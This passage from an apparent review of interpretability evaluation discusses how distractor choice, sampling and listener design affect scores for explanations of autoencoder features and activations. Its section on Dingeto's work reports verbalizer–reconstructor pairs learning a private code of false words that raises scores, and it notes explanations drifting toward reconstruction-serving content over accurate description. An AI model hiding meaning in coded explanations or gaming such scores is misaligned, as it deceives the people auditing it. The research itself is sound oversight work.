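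Krichene and Rendle's second correction replaces the metric with a new list of scores, one for each possible sampled rank. They choose the scores that minimise the squared bias plus a constant γ times the variance, summed over all true ranks. This did better than scaling up the rank, but the researcher has to choose γ. Krichene and Rendle recommend avoiding sampling wherever possible, and otherwise repeating the evaluation with different samples.

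Li and colleagues are more optimistic about sampling. Their estimator gives variance less weight when there are more test cases, because noise averages out. It also estimates the distribution of true ranks from the sampled ranks, instead of assuming that all ranks are equally common. With samples of 100 items, its average error in recall (relative to the exact value, over cut-offs from 1 to 50) was 3–5% on one dataset and 4–15% on another. Krichene and Rendle's second correction had errors of 3–9% and 10–23%.

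No estimator can recover information that the sample doesn't contain. If a source ranks first among 100 sampled items, its true rank could be 1 or 100, a region Li and colleagues call the blind spot. They address it with adaptive sampling, which starts with a small sample and keeps doubling it until another item outranks the source or the sample reaches 3,200 items. Most of the computation therefore goes to the tests that need a finer measurement.

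On the first dataset, adaptive sampling reduced the average error in NDCG to 1.4–1.8%, from 2.6–4.3% for the best methods with fixed samples of 500, even though the adaptive samples averaged only 260 to 310 items. With fixed samples of that size, the estimators identified the best of five recommenders in 52 to 74 of 100 repetitions, depending on the metric and estimator. Adaptive sampling did so in 68 to 84, so it still chose the wrong winner in at least 16.

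Hidasi and Czapp argue that sampling is usually unnecessary. They ranked 172,756 items for each of 887,369 tests in 205 seconds on one graphics processor. If a full evaluation is too slow, they suggest running fewer tests and keeping every candidate. Keeping every candidate suits explanation tests in which the listener compares vectors, since a dictionary of 10,000 features is small compared with their set of items. Adaptive sampling makes more sense when a language model reads the candidates, as long as it scores each one separately.

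Activations have no complete catalogue, because a model produces new ones for every text. The researcher therefore has to choose the n in the correction and state it.

### How stable are scores for features?

Tests of features have a noise problem as well, since they usually rely on a few texts per feature. In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change with the details of the test. They explained features from sparse autoencoders for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 features per experiment, and varied one choice at a time:

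- the corpus that supplied the texts (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub)
- the draw of activating texts (five draws of 10 texts from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly)
- the model that wrote the explanation (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)
- the architecture of the autoencoder (three types)

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The metrics were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, Gemini Flash rates how clearly each text fits the explanation, and the score is high if the texts that fit are also the ones that activate the feature most strongly.

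The next table shows how they divide the variance in scores among the five choices, in percent.

| Model | Metric | Corpus | Draw | Explaining model | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia-160M | Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia-160M | Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
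| Apertus-8B | Simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus-8B | Detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus-8B | Fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus-8B | Purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Corpus and draw together account for most of the variance in every row except fuzzing on Apertus-8B. Researchers often use these scores to compare architectures, but architecture accounts for 3% or less of the variance in every row except detection on Apertus-8B. There, one architecture averaged 0.70 and the other two 0.62. But the higher-scoring architecture also averaged 0.62 in the experiment on explaining models, so even this gap may come from the way the test was set up.

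These percentages are approximate because Van der Ben and colleagues did not test every combination of choices. Their statistical model also has no separate term for random scoring noise, so that noise is counted under one of the five headings. Some of the corpus effect is legitimate, because a feature that responds to code may well score differently on Wikipedia.

The choice of texts also changed which features scored highest. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten best features under different conditions and divided the overlap by the overlap expected by chance. For simulation, the overlap between two draws of texts was 0.8 times chance on Pythia-160M and 1.0 times on Apertus-8B. For detection, it was 2.1 times chance on Pythia-160M and 1.0 times on Apertus-8B. On Pythia-160M, two draws therefore shared about one of their ten best features for detection, while two wordings of the same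 explanations shared about nine.

One feature of Pythia-160M shows that the choice of texts can change a score even when the explanation barely changes. In all five draws, the feature's explanation was some version of "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

Other details of the experiment probably exaggerate the instability. A detection score based on yes-or-no answers about ten activating texts and ten others can only be a multiple of 0.05, so many features tie and the top ten depends partly on how the ties are broken. The published simulation prompt specifies one number per text instead of one per token, which would make each score a correlation over very few points.

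The draws also look unusual. Average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia-160M, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus-8B. Independent draws for more than 150 features should have nearly equal averages, and the two models should not show the same pattern. This may be because each draw used the same random seed for every feature, and so took texts from the same places in every list of 100. A shift that affects all features equally would add to the variance due to the draw without changing the order of the features. The overlap between the top tens is therefore better evidence of reordering than the percentages are.

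Chen found much more stable rankings in a smaller comparison of 49 GPT-2 small features with one scoring model. The average simulation score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored texts to 0.331 on new extracts from web pages, but the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. Choosing between explanations of the same feature was harder. The best explanation differed between two halves of the same set of texts for 25% to 31% of features, about as often as it differed between the stored and new texts.

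Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several draws of distractors before comparing architectures, to check whether features keep their scores and the same ones rank highest. This can reveal noise, but not the bias from a small pool. Dallmann and colleagues repeated each sampled evaluation 20 times, and the standard deviation of the scores rounded to zero at three decimal places, but the recommenders were still ranked in the wrong order.

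## What happens when the distractors resemble the right answer?

Scores usually fall when the distractors resemble the source, and they can fall the most for vague explanations. A vague explanation fits both the source and anything similar to it, so a test can expose the vagueness only if the pool contains something similar to the source, which is rare when distractors are chosen at random.

### Why vague explanations do well on random texts

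EleutherAI's example of a feature for the word "stop" comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues' *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and point out that the explanation "the word stop" still gets a high simulation score. This explanation has good recall (the share of activating texts that it fits) but poor precision (the share of the texts it fits that are activating).

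In a detection test, a listener that applies this explanation perfectly says "yes" to every text containing "stop". It therefore accepts all the activating texts. Let h be the share of non-activating texts that contain "stop" without the negation. The listener wrongly accepts these and gets the remaining 1 − h right, so

balanced accuracy = (1 + (1 − h))/2 = 1 − h/2

The table compares this explanation with the correct one and with one that is too narrow, assuming that half of the activating texts contain "don't" and half contain "can't".

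| Explanation | h = 0 | h = 0.5 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "stop" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The broad explanation beats the narrow one when h is below 0.5 and loses to it when h is above 0.5. In general, an explanation that fits only a share r of the activating texts, and no others, scores (1 + r)/2. The broad explanation beats it whenever h < 1 − r. (The same values hold for the AUC if the listener answers only yes or no and ties count as half.)

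With random texts, h is close to zero. If one token in 10,000 is "stop", about 0.3% of 32-token texts contain it. A set of 50 random texts then has no "stop" 85% of the time, and the broad explanation gets the same perfect score as the correct one. Random texts therefore penalise explanations for being too narrow but hardly ever for being too broad, so researchers who pick the highest-scoring explanation will tend to pick broad ones. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in larger autoencoders, whose features are rarer and more specific.

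*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two real cases. Neuronpedia explained one feature as web development instructions, but the feature responds to the programming language Dart, including names such as "package:flutter". Texts that a model wrote to fit Neuronpedia's explanation did not activate the feature at all. The existing explanation of another feature was "third-person singular verbs", but that feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

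The detection test of van der Ben and colleagues makes both the right answers and the distractors easy to identify, because it uses the texts that activate a feature most strongly as right answers and random texts as distractors.

### Three ways to find hard distractors

The most common method uses the autoencoder itself. Its decoder has one vector for each feature, called the feature's decoder direction, and features with similar directions tend to respond to similar texts. To find hard distractors for a feature, a researcher can:

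1. calculate the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of every other feature
2. take the most similar features, such as the nearest ten
3. collect texts on which these neighbours are active
4. run the model on the texts and discard any that also activate the original feature

The last step matters because neighbouring features are often active on the same texts. If a researcher skips it and a share c of the distractors activate the feature, a perfect explanation scores 1 − c/2. A vague explanation that fits a share c of the distractors gets the same penalty, so the researcher can't tell from the score whether the explanation is bad or the pool is badly built.

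Even with this step, an inactive feature does not always mean that the pattern is missing. Many autoencoders allow only a fixed number of features, such as 64, to be active on each token, so stronger features can keep a feature inactive on a text that fits its correct explanation. The test is also likely to be harder with a larger dictionary, because the nearest ten features are likely to be closer.

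Another method is to use a text-embedding model to find the texts in the corpus that are nearest to an activating text but do not activate the feature. The size of the dictionary no longer matters, but embeddings mainly capture the topic of a text. This should work well for the Dart feature, since the nearest texts are likely to be about other programming languages. It may not work well for the "stop" feature. If an activating text is about quitting smoking, its nearest neighbours will also be about smoking, but few of them may contain the word "stop", so h could remain close to zero.

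EleutherAI also suggested embedding the explanation instead. This finds texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature, which directly tests whether the explanation is too broad. The drawback is that each explanation gets its own distractors, so two explanations of the same feature are no longer evaluated on the same candidates.

The third method is to have a language model write texts that might contradict the explanation. For "the word stop", it might write "The bus will stop here", which is a counterexample if the feature stays inactive. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, apply this idea to features that seem to represent reasoning. They insert tokens associated with a feature into other text to see whether the tokens alone activate it, and they use a language model to search for counterexamples. The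 conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, reports that these counterexamples include versions of reasoning texts that no longer activate the feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues conclude that such features can respond to simple cues that tend to occur alongside reasoning.

EleutherAI considered written counterexamples in 2024 but thought that models were not good at writing texts that almost contain a concept. Better models reduce this problem, but if the researcher keeps only the texts that break an explanation, h is 1 by construction. Every explanation that the model breaks then scores 0.5, whether one attempt in two succeeded or one in a thousand. The success rate is more informative, though it depends on the model that writes the texts. Written texts may also differ in style from the corpus texts around them, so a listener could identify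 them without using the explanation.

In the version of this method for lineups of explanations, a model creates a distractor by changing one claim in the true explanation. With any of these methods, some hard distractors may be correct answers.

### How far scores fall

In its 2024 neighbour test, EleutherAI took the ten texts that most strongly activated each of a feature's ten nearest neighbours and used them as the non-activating texts. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance, then recovered as the neighbours became more distant.

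A score at chance means the listener accepted the neighbours' texts as often as the feature's own. EleutherAI concluded that the explanations were not precise enough, but acknowledged that it had not removed texts on which both features were active. The score therefore fell because of both vague explanations and mislabelled texts, but how much each contributed is unknown.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) chose non-activating sentences that resemble the activating ones. They report that these sentences falsify explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. They say explanations tend to be too broad and to overlook that one feature can respond to several unrelated patterns. They propose explanations with separate components that a model refines step by step.

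*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. In many language models, a few dimensions of the activation take extremely large values on certain tokens. As a result, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along a single direction. A standard autoencoder uses dozens of features to rebuild this direction. Delisle and Tan propose a method called bypass, which removes the direction before training and adds it back afterwards.

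They explained features from standard and bypass autoencoders for eight models. From each autoencoder they took 100 random features and the 100 most important ones, meaning those whose removal does most damage to the model's predictions. One language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature. Another read the explanation and scored up to 50 texts from each of three groups:

- texts on which the feature is active
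- random texts on which it is inactive
- texts on which it is inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction is active

The same explanations are tested against both kinds of distractor, and no distractor activates the feature. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B alternated as explainer and listener. The table shows the AUC averaged over the eight models and both role assignments.

| Features | Autoencoder | Random distractors | Hard distractors | Drop |
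|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard | 0.774 | 0.678 | 0.096 |
| Random | Bypass | 0.767 | 0.677 | 0.090 |
| Most important | Standard | 0.663 | 0.601 | 0.062 |
| Most important | Bypass | 0.737 | 0.618 | 0.118 |

For random features from standard autoencoders, random distractors outscore an activating text in 23% of pairs, and hard distractors do so in 32%. With hard distractors, the explanations lose about a third of their margin over guessing but stay well above chance. This suggests that texts activating both features caused part of the fall that EleutherAI saw. The comparison is loose because the models and the metric differ, and because EleutherAI used the texts that most strongly activated the nearest neighbours.

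Scores fell in 63 of the 64 cases behind these averages. The exception is the important standard features of Qwen-2.5-7B, whose score rose from 0.586 to 0.625 when Mistral wrote the explanations. One possible reason is that two features can have similar decoder directions simply because both help to rebuild the dominant direction. Their texts may then have nothing else in common, so the "hard" distractors would not be hard to tell from the right answer.

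### People choosing between images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran a comparable test with people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants reference images for one unit of an image-recognition network, then asked which of two new images activates the unit strongly. The references serve as the explanation, and the wrong image is the only distractor, so chance accuracy is 50%. Participants were 92% accurate when the references were natural photographs and 82% accurate when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the unit.

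The two new images came from opposite ends of the unit's range, which makes the choice as easy as possible. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, also tried pairs from less extreme parts of the range, and accuracy fell. In these pairs, the right answer was a weaker example and the distractor resembled it more closely, so the fall can't be attributed to the distractor alone. A detection test that replaced both the strongest activating texts and the random ones would have the same problem. Delisle and Tan avoid it by changing only the distractors.

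### Does the better method stay ahead?

Among the most important features, bypass leads the standard autoencoder by an average of 0.074 when the distractors are random, but by only 0.017 when they are hard. The switch to hard distractors changes the winner in three of the 16 comparisons (eight models, each with two assignments of roles).

| Model and explainer | Random: standard | Random: bypass | Hard: standard | Hard: bypass |
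|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mistral | 0.665 | 0.715 | 0.629 | 0.619 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral | 0.586 | 0.699 | 0.625 | 0.621 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Qwen | 0.761 | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.602 |

With random distractors, only the Gemma lead was small enough to be noise. On Qwen-2.5-7B, bypass led by 0.113 with random distractors (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.158). With hard distractors it trailed by 0.004, which is best read as a tie, especially since Delisle and Tan give no intervals for the hard distractors. On Llama-3.1-8B, the standard autoencoder was already ahead, and hard distractors roughly doubled its lead, from about 0.10 to 0.19.

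A feature's neighbours presumably come from its own autoencoder, so the two methods face different hard distractors. Bypass features may have neighbours that are closer in meaning, so it would be a mistake to conclude that their explanations are worse than they appeared with random distractors. To rule out a difference in neighbours, a researcher could choose the hard texts by a rule that doesn't involve either autoencoder, such as similarity in embedding space, and apply it to both methods.

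*Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) fixes the types of pool in advance. Simple learning programs see five example images for each of several invented words, such as "slithy", and must then find an image that fits a given word from a pool. The pools include random ones of 5, 10 and 25 images and a hard one of 10, whose distractors are the wrong images that look most like the right ones. Comparing the hard pool with the random pool of 10 isolates the effect of similarity, because the two are the same size.

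Vera compares a learner that remembers individual examples with one that averages them into a single prototype. For words that cover two related categories, the learner that remembers examples scores higher in every type of pool. In the hard pool, it scores 0.380 against 0.306. Its lead is largest in random pools, so here too harder candidates narrow the gap.

Another way to control difficulty is to fill the pool by a fixed rule. Zhang, Hashimoto and Hirasawa (2025), in *Evaluating the Capability of Video Question Generation for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, test whether a model's question about a moment in a video retrieves an expert's comment on that moment. Each pool has 50 comments. The distractors come from other moments of the same video, and from other videos of the same activity only if there are too few. Zhang and colleagues explain that if a pool held one comment on rock climbing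 and the rest were about cooking, any general question about climbing would retrieve the right one.

In these pools, questions written by a model that could see the expert's comment rank a right comment first 66% of the time, compared with 11% for questions from the best video model and 5% for a random order. The rule keeps the pool size constant, but the difficulty still varies. Most of the videos have 20 to 50 comments, so a video with 20 needs at least 30 easier distractors from elsewhere.

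### Are hard distractors realistic?

Hard distractors are rare in ordinary text, so an AUC of 0.68 on the texts of neighbouring features is not an estimate of an explanation's accuracy there. The score also depends on which neighbours the researcher chooses, since scores in EleutherAI's test changed with the neighbours' distance.

But a high score on random texts can be just as misleading about ordinary use. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" only when it follows "don't" or "can't", and that of every 10,000 texts, 32 contain "stop" and two of those activate the feature. Someone who uses the explanation "the word stop" to find activating texts will collect all 32, so the precision is 6%. Yet the balanced accuracy on random texts is above 0.998, because balanced accuracy gives the activating texts half the total weight, although they make up only 0.02% of the corpus.

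All 30 mistakes are hard distractors. They are 0.3% of the texts, but they determine whether the explanation is any use for searching.

Researchers can measure precision without choosing distractors if matching an explanation to a text takes very little compute. Gao and colleagues did this by using short token patterns, some with wildcards, instead of English explanations. They built each pattern by cutting an activating text to the shortest ending that still activates the feature, then checking which of the remaining tokens could be replaced by any token. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. The patterns can't express most of what an English explanation can, but Gao and colleagues thought measuring precision for English explanations would take too much compute when GPT-4 had to simulate the feature on every text.

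Hard distractors make that measurement practical for English explanations, as long as the researcher records how common such texts are. In the example, a listener could read samples of texts with and without "stop". Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the corpus gives the number of mistakes to expect in ordinary text. With random sampling, the listener would have to read about 10,000 texts to find 30 of these mistakes.

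Some uses need no such conversion. A researcher who wants to change how a model writes Dart code has to pick the right feature from a dictionary that may also have features for JavaScript, HTML and web development in general. The alternatives are the feature's neighbours, and an explanation that doesn't distinguish the feature from them will lead to the wrong choice, however well it does on random texts.

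## Does finding the right activation show that the explanation is true?

An explanation can lead a listener to the right activation and still be false. Suppose a user asks how to comply with trademark law, and the explanation of the model's activation mentions copyright law instead. If the other candidates come from random conversations about recipes, homework or code, the explanation probably still fits the trademark conversation best. A true explanation can also be too general for the listener to pick out the right activation.

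| | Finds its activation in a random pool | Does not find it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "The user asks about trademark compliance" | "The model is processing text" |
| False | "The user asks about copyright compliance" | "The user wants a soup recipe" |

A retrieval test with random distractors distinguishes the left column from the right. It would distinguish the top row from the bottom only if the pool included an activation that the false explanation fits better, such as one from a conversation about copyright.

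### Accurate retrieval from poor descriptions

Chalnev did not take the 95.7% accuracy among 1,000 activations as evidence of good descriptions, and other tests of the same system support that caution. In one test, a language model used each description to answer a yes-or-no question about the original text, such as whether its sentiment was positive. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, were more accurate on the same questions. When the questions were about which language a text was in, the language model's answers were little better than guessing (51% to 55%) until Chalnev trained a version of the system on multilingual text.

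Another test used unfinished arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =". The descriptions mostly mentioned numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer was. A probe on the same activations correctly predicted the first digit of the answer in every problem of medium difficulty, so the activations held information that the descriptions left out.

Many of the descriptions had the right structure but the wrong details. For a story in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description was about Sarah giving away marbles. Such a description is enough to find the right activation unless the pool contains another story about someone giving things away.

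### Changing one claim

Denamganaï used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to measure the difference between finding an activation and describing it accurately. In the lineups described earlier, the reconstructor was the listener and the distractors were explanations of other activations. The activation's own explanation won all 320 comparisons.

Denamganaï then replaced these distractors with false versions of the true explanation. Another language model changed one, two or four claims and kept the grammar, length and structure, so 96% to 98% of the tokens stayed the same. A changed claim counted as false if its new content appeared nowhere in the conversation. The main results use only versions that a separate model judged to have changed in meaning.

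For one conversation, the explanation contained nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The false version only replaced "trademark" with "copyright", so eight of its nine claims were still true.

The true explanation won 60.2% of comparisons against versions with one false claim, averaged over the 35 conversations that had a usable false version. Guessing would score 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73% (standard error 6.7 percentage points), so the listener may have been guessing or may have been modestly able to spot the false claim. Changing more claims made little difference. The average was between 56% and 64% for each of the three numbers of false claims tested.

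One could object that editing an explanation breaks it, so that the reconstructor treats every edited version as noise. To check this, Denamganaï repeated the retrieval test among 40 activations, using the false versions in place of the originals. The false versions led to the right activation 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals, so these accuracies alone don't show which set of explanations contained the false claims.

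Denamganaï also reports top-1 accuracies of 26% to 37% in the lineups with false versions, against a chance level of 11%. This looks better than the pairwise result partly because the 11% assumes eight distractors, and many lineups had fewer. Of the 320 planned versions with one false claim, 119 were missing, which leaves an average of five per conversation. With five distractors, a random guess is right 17% of the time.

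There is some evidence that the listener detected the false claims. Denamganaï tried six mechanical ways of swapping a single word without deliberately making a claim false, and the true explanation beat these edits 48% to 51% of the time. It beat the false versions more often than it beat matched word swaps for all three numbers of claims, although the differences were only borderline significant (p = 0.048, 0.096 and 0.075). Denamganaï had predicted the opposite, that fluent falsehoods would be harder to reject than clumsy swaps.

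### Why the listener barely notices

The reconstructor's vector is usually about 22° away from the true activation. Changing one token moves it by 1.6° on average, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. A sideways step like this hardly changes the distance to the target. If the step is exactly perpendicular, the new error θ satisfies

cos θ = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

which gives θ ≈ 22.06°. The error has grown by only about 0.06°, which is also what Denamganaï measured for explanations with one false claim.

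| Change to the explanation | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Words replaced by the verbalizer's own alternatives | 0.24° |
| Light paraphrase that keeps every claim | 1.78° |
| Explanation of another activation | 23.86° |

A true explanation in new words therefore loses about 30 times as much accuracy as a false one in nearly the same words.

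Denamganaï suggests this happens because the reconstructor responds to how much the wording has changed, and hardly at all to whether the change makes a claim false. Training rewards an explanation when the reconstructor can rebuild one activation from it, but never compares two explanations of the same activation, so nothing trains the pair to distinguish a true explanation from a false one.

Denamganaï also gives a conjecture about how close to chance such a listener must be. Suppose that an edit to a share w of the words moves the reconstructed vector by an angle of at most Lw, and that the gap between the two explanations' scores varies normally between conversations with standard deviation σ. Then

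lineup AUC ≤ 1/2 + CLw / (σ√(2π))

where C is a constant that depends on the geometry. The average gap can be at most CLw. The √(2π) comes from the peak height of the normal curve, which limits how far a small average gap can raise the share of wins above one half. With w around 0.02, the AUC has to be near 1/2 unless L is large compared with σ. Denamganaï has not tested the two assumptions.

The 60.2% could have another cause. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they might develop their own way of using words, and the reconstructor could then misinterpret text from any other source. In a second experiment, with 60 conversations, an outside model paraphrased the explanations. The median paraphrase moved the reconstructed vector only 2.1% as far as substituting another activation's explanation would, and retrieval accuracy stayed at 91.7%. Shuffling the words of the original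 explanation moved the vector 15.2% as far. The reconstructor can evidently interpret English written by another model, though the outside model and the autoencoder both derive from Qwen2.5-7B and may use words in similar ways.

### Limits of the experiment

Denamganaï tested one autoencoder with one random seed. All the false claims were made by editing the verbalizer's text, and the errors a verbalizer makes on its own may be easier or harder to detect.

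The lineups also cover only claims that someone could check by reading the conversation. Denamganaï did not test, for comparison, a listener that reads the transcript but never sees the activation. Such a listener might well get nearly every answer right, since "copyright" does not occur in a conversation about trademarks. People who audit models care more about claims that can't be checked against the transcript, such as what the model intends to do, and the reconstructor might be better or worse at those.

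The listener's scoring method may also discard information. Denamganaï trained a small classifier on the reconstructor's output to tell original explanations from cosmetically damaged versions. It reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.53 for the cosine similarity used in the lineups. Nobody has yet tried the classifier on the versions with false claims.

A different pool could make retrieval sensitive to the claim. A researcher could replace "trademark" with "copyright" in the conversation, run the model on the edited version, and add the resulting activation to the pool. A listener that interprets the claim correctly should then match the true explanation to the original activation and the false one to the new activation. The new activation is a hard distractor, as described in the previous section, built around a single claim. Denamganaï did not include such pairs.

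### Which claims does the reconstruction depend on?

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a released autoencoder for the same model family one claim at a time. The audit starts from a normalised reconstruction score,

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − f) / (1 − f)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, h is the original, and f is the average similarity between rebuilt activations and unrelated ones. The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. Dingeto had a language model change one claim to a false or different alternative, recalculated r, and called the claim grounded if r fell by more than a threshold.

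The unedited explanations averaged 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. For nearly all of the claims, substituting a different one left the score about the same.

These percentages are lower bounds, because reconstruction can miss content that an activation encodes. In a check with a topic the activation was known to encode, reconstruction detected it only 28% of the time. Even if the audit missed the same share of specific claims, the corrected figure at the middle threshold would be under 10%.

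The score seems to depend on the general subject of the text. Dingeto found that it fell only to 0.75 after paraphrasing the explanations, but to 0.04 after masking the content words. One wrong name or date has little effect on the score when many other words are on the right subject.

The results depend heavily on how the edits are made. Dingeto's first editing model often rewrote the surrounding text along with the claim, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded. The published figures come from a second model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

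Dingeto's results also suggest that the reconstructor may be better at recognising true claims than 60.2% implies. Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original explanation is true, but Dingeto found that about 75% of the claims in a random sample of explanations were false. If a claim was already false before Denamganaï's editing model changed it, the listener is choosing between two falsehoods and can't be expected to beat 50%. If half of the edited claims were already false, the listener would have to choose correctly in about 70% of the other comparisons to average 60.2%. If three quarters were, it would need about 91%. These figures are only illustrations, because the two experiments used different texts and kinds of claim.

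In small models trained on artificial stories, Dingeto found that false claims can raise an explanation's score. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The explanation put Mia at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94, and changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score. The verbalizer and reconstructor had come to use the wrong words as a code. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

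A second reconstructor, trained without seeing the pair's outputs, did not learn the same code. When it did the scoring, the share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. A code like this would raise the score in a retrieval test whose listener was trained with the verbalizer, so the test is worth repeating with an independent listener. Denamganaï found little sign of a code when paraphrasing the released autoencoder's explanations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one in theirs when they paraphrased explanations or translated them into French.

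### Pointing to a state and explaining its role

The claims in these experiments are about the text, but Šekrst and Geld are more concerned with claims about what an activation does inside the model. In one of their examples, an explanation lists some words that activate a state, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list identifies the state, and the added claim characterises it by describing its role.

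They argue that the first part may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the vector. In that case, deleting the second part leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words move the rebuilt vector. A false account whose words produce a vector in the same region scores as well as the true one. The same applies to retrieval, since a listener that compares vectors picks whichever activation is closest.

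Retrieval tests differ from tests in which researchers intervene in the model. When Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for Texas that became active before the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played some other role, the model would probably not have given that answer. "The Lone Star State" identifies Texas as well as "the state where Dallas is" does, but only the second phrase hints at how the model gets from the question to the answer.

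Words about a state's role do sometimes affect the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, the rebuilt activation changed enough to alter the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that the score depends on where the words move the vector, whether or not they describe the state's role correctly. Researchers learned that the state mattered by observing the model's answers.

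This reply seems right. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the case where the second part has no effect at all is an idealisation, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it. Denamganaï's measurements fit the weaker version, in which a change matters to the extent that it moves the vector. But they concern only claims about the text, and no one has run the equivalent lineups for claims about a state's role.

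### Retrieval as a necessary check

A failed retrieval is often more informative than a successful one. When retrieval from a random pool fails, the explanation may be too vague or describe something else. The listener could also have caused the failure, since about 5% of Denamganaï's paraphrases badly disrupted the reconstruction even though a judge found that they preserved the meaning.

An explanation can be true and still fail retrieval. For example, "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, so it can't single out the right one. Denamganaï defines the informativeness of an explanation as −log μ, where μ is the share of activations it is true of. This explanation has μ = 1, so its informativeness is zero, while an explanation that is true of one activation in 1,000 has an informativeness of log 1,000. A useful explanation has to be both true and informative, and retrieval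 checks whether it is informative.

Checking only whether an explanation's claims are true has its own problems. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded a verbalizer throughout training for claims that a language model judged to be true. False claims became rarer, but the explanations became vague and hedged. For a university notice about a Korean language programme, the explanation mentioned an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Adding the reward only for the last 50 training steps improved accuracy with a much smaller rise in vagueness.

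The best evidence that reconstruction goes along with useful content comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, who used five evaluations in which they knew what information the activation should contain. For autoencoders trained on three Claude models, scores rose during training as reconstruction improved. Some gains were small. On one classification task, the score of the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

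Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted single claims from explanations and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. So the reconstructor responds to truth on average, but the pattern was noisy, and they call the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims.

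Šekrst and Geld read the same result as a sign that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the text, and that true claims do better because they are the closest on average. They also point out that if training effectively penalised false claims, their rate should fall as training continues, but it stayed roughly flat.

Other evidence suggests that reconstruction is a better guide early in training than later. Scores on every evaluation that Bazzani and Mossing ran improved during the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but explanations became worse at indicating when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. They suggest that explanations lose details that help reconstruction little and gain ones that help it more.

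Comparing autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations can also be misleading. The one for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less well than the two for smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of the five evaluations. Denamganaï cites a more extreme case. Researchers trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B from ordinary summaries and another from deliberately false ones. The first explained 70% of the variance in the activations and the second explained 68%, but a judge found 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second one's.

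### Tests that check the content instead

One alternative is to ask questions about the original text and answer them from the explanation alone. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a system that tries to recover a short text from its last activation. For each text, a language model writes one question about the gist and one about a detail. A second model answers them using only the recovered text, and a judge compares its answers with the original text.

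Their example is a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, hosted by Carl Reiner. A description that names the wrong host could easily find the right activation among random texts, but it would fail a question about who hosted the ceremony. The question test has no distractors, so the choice of candidates can't affect the score, though the model's choice of questions can.

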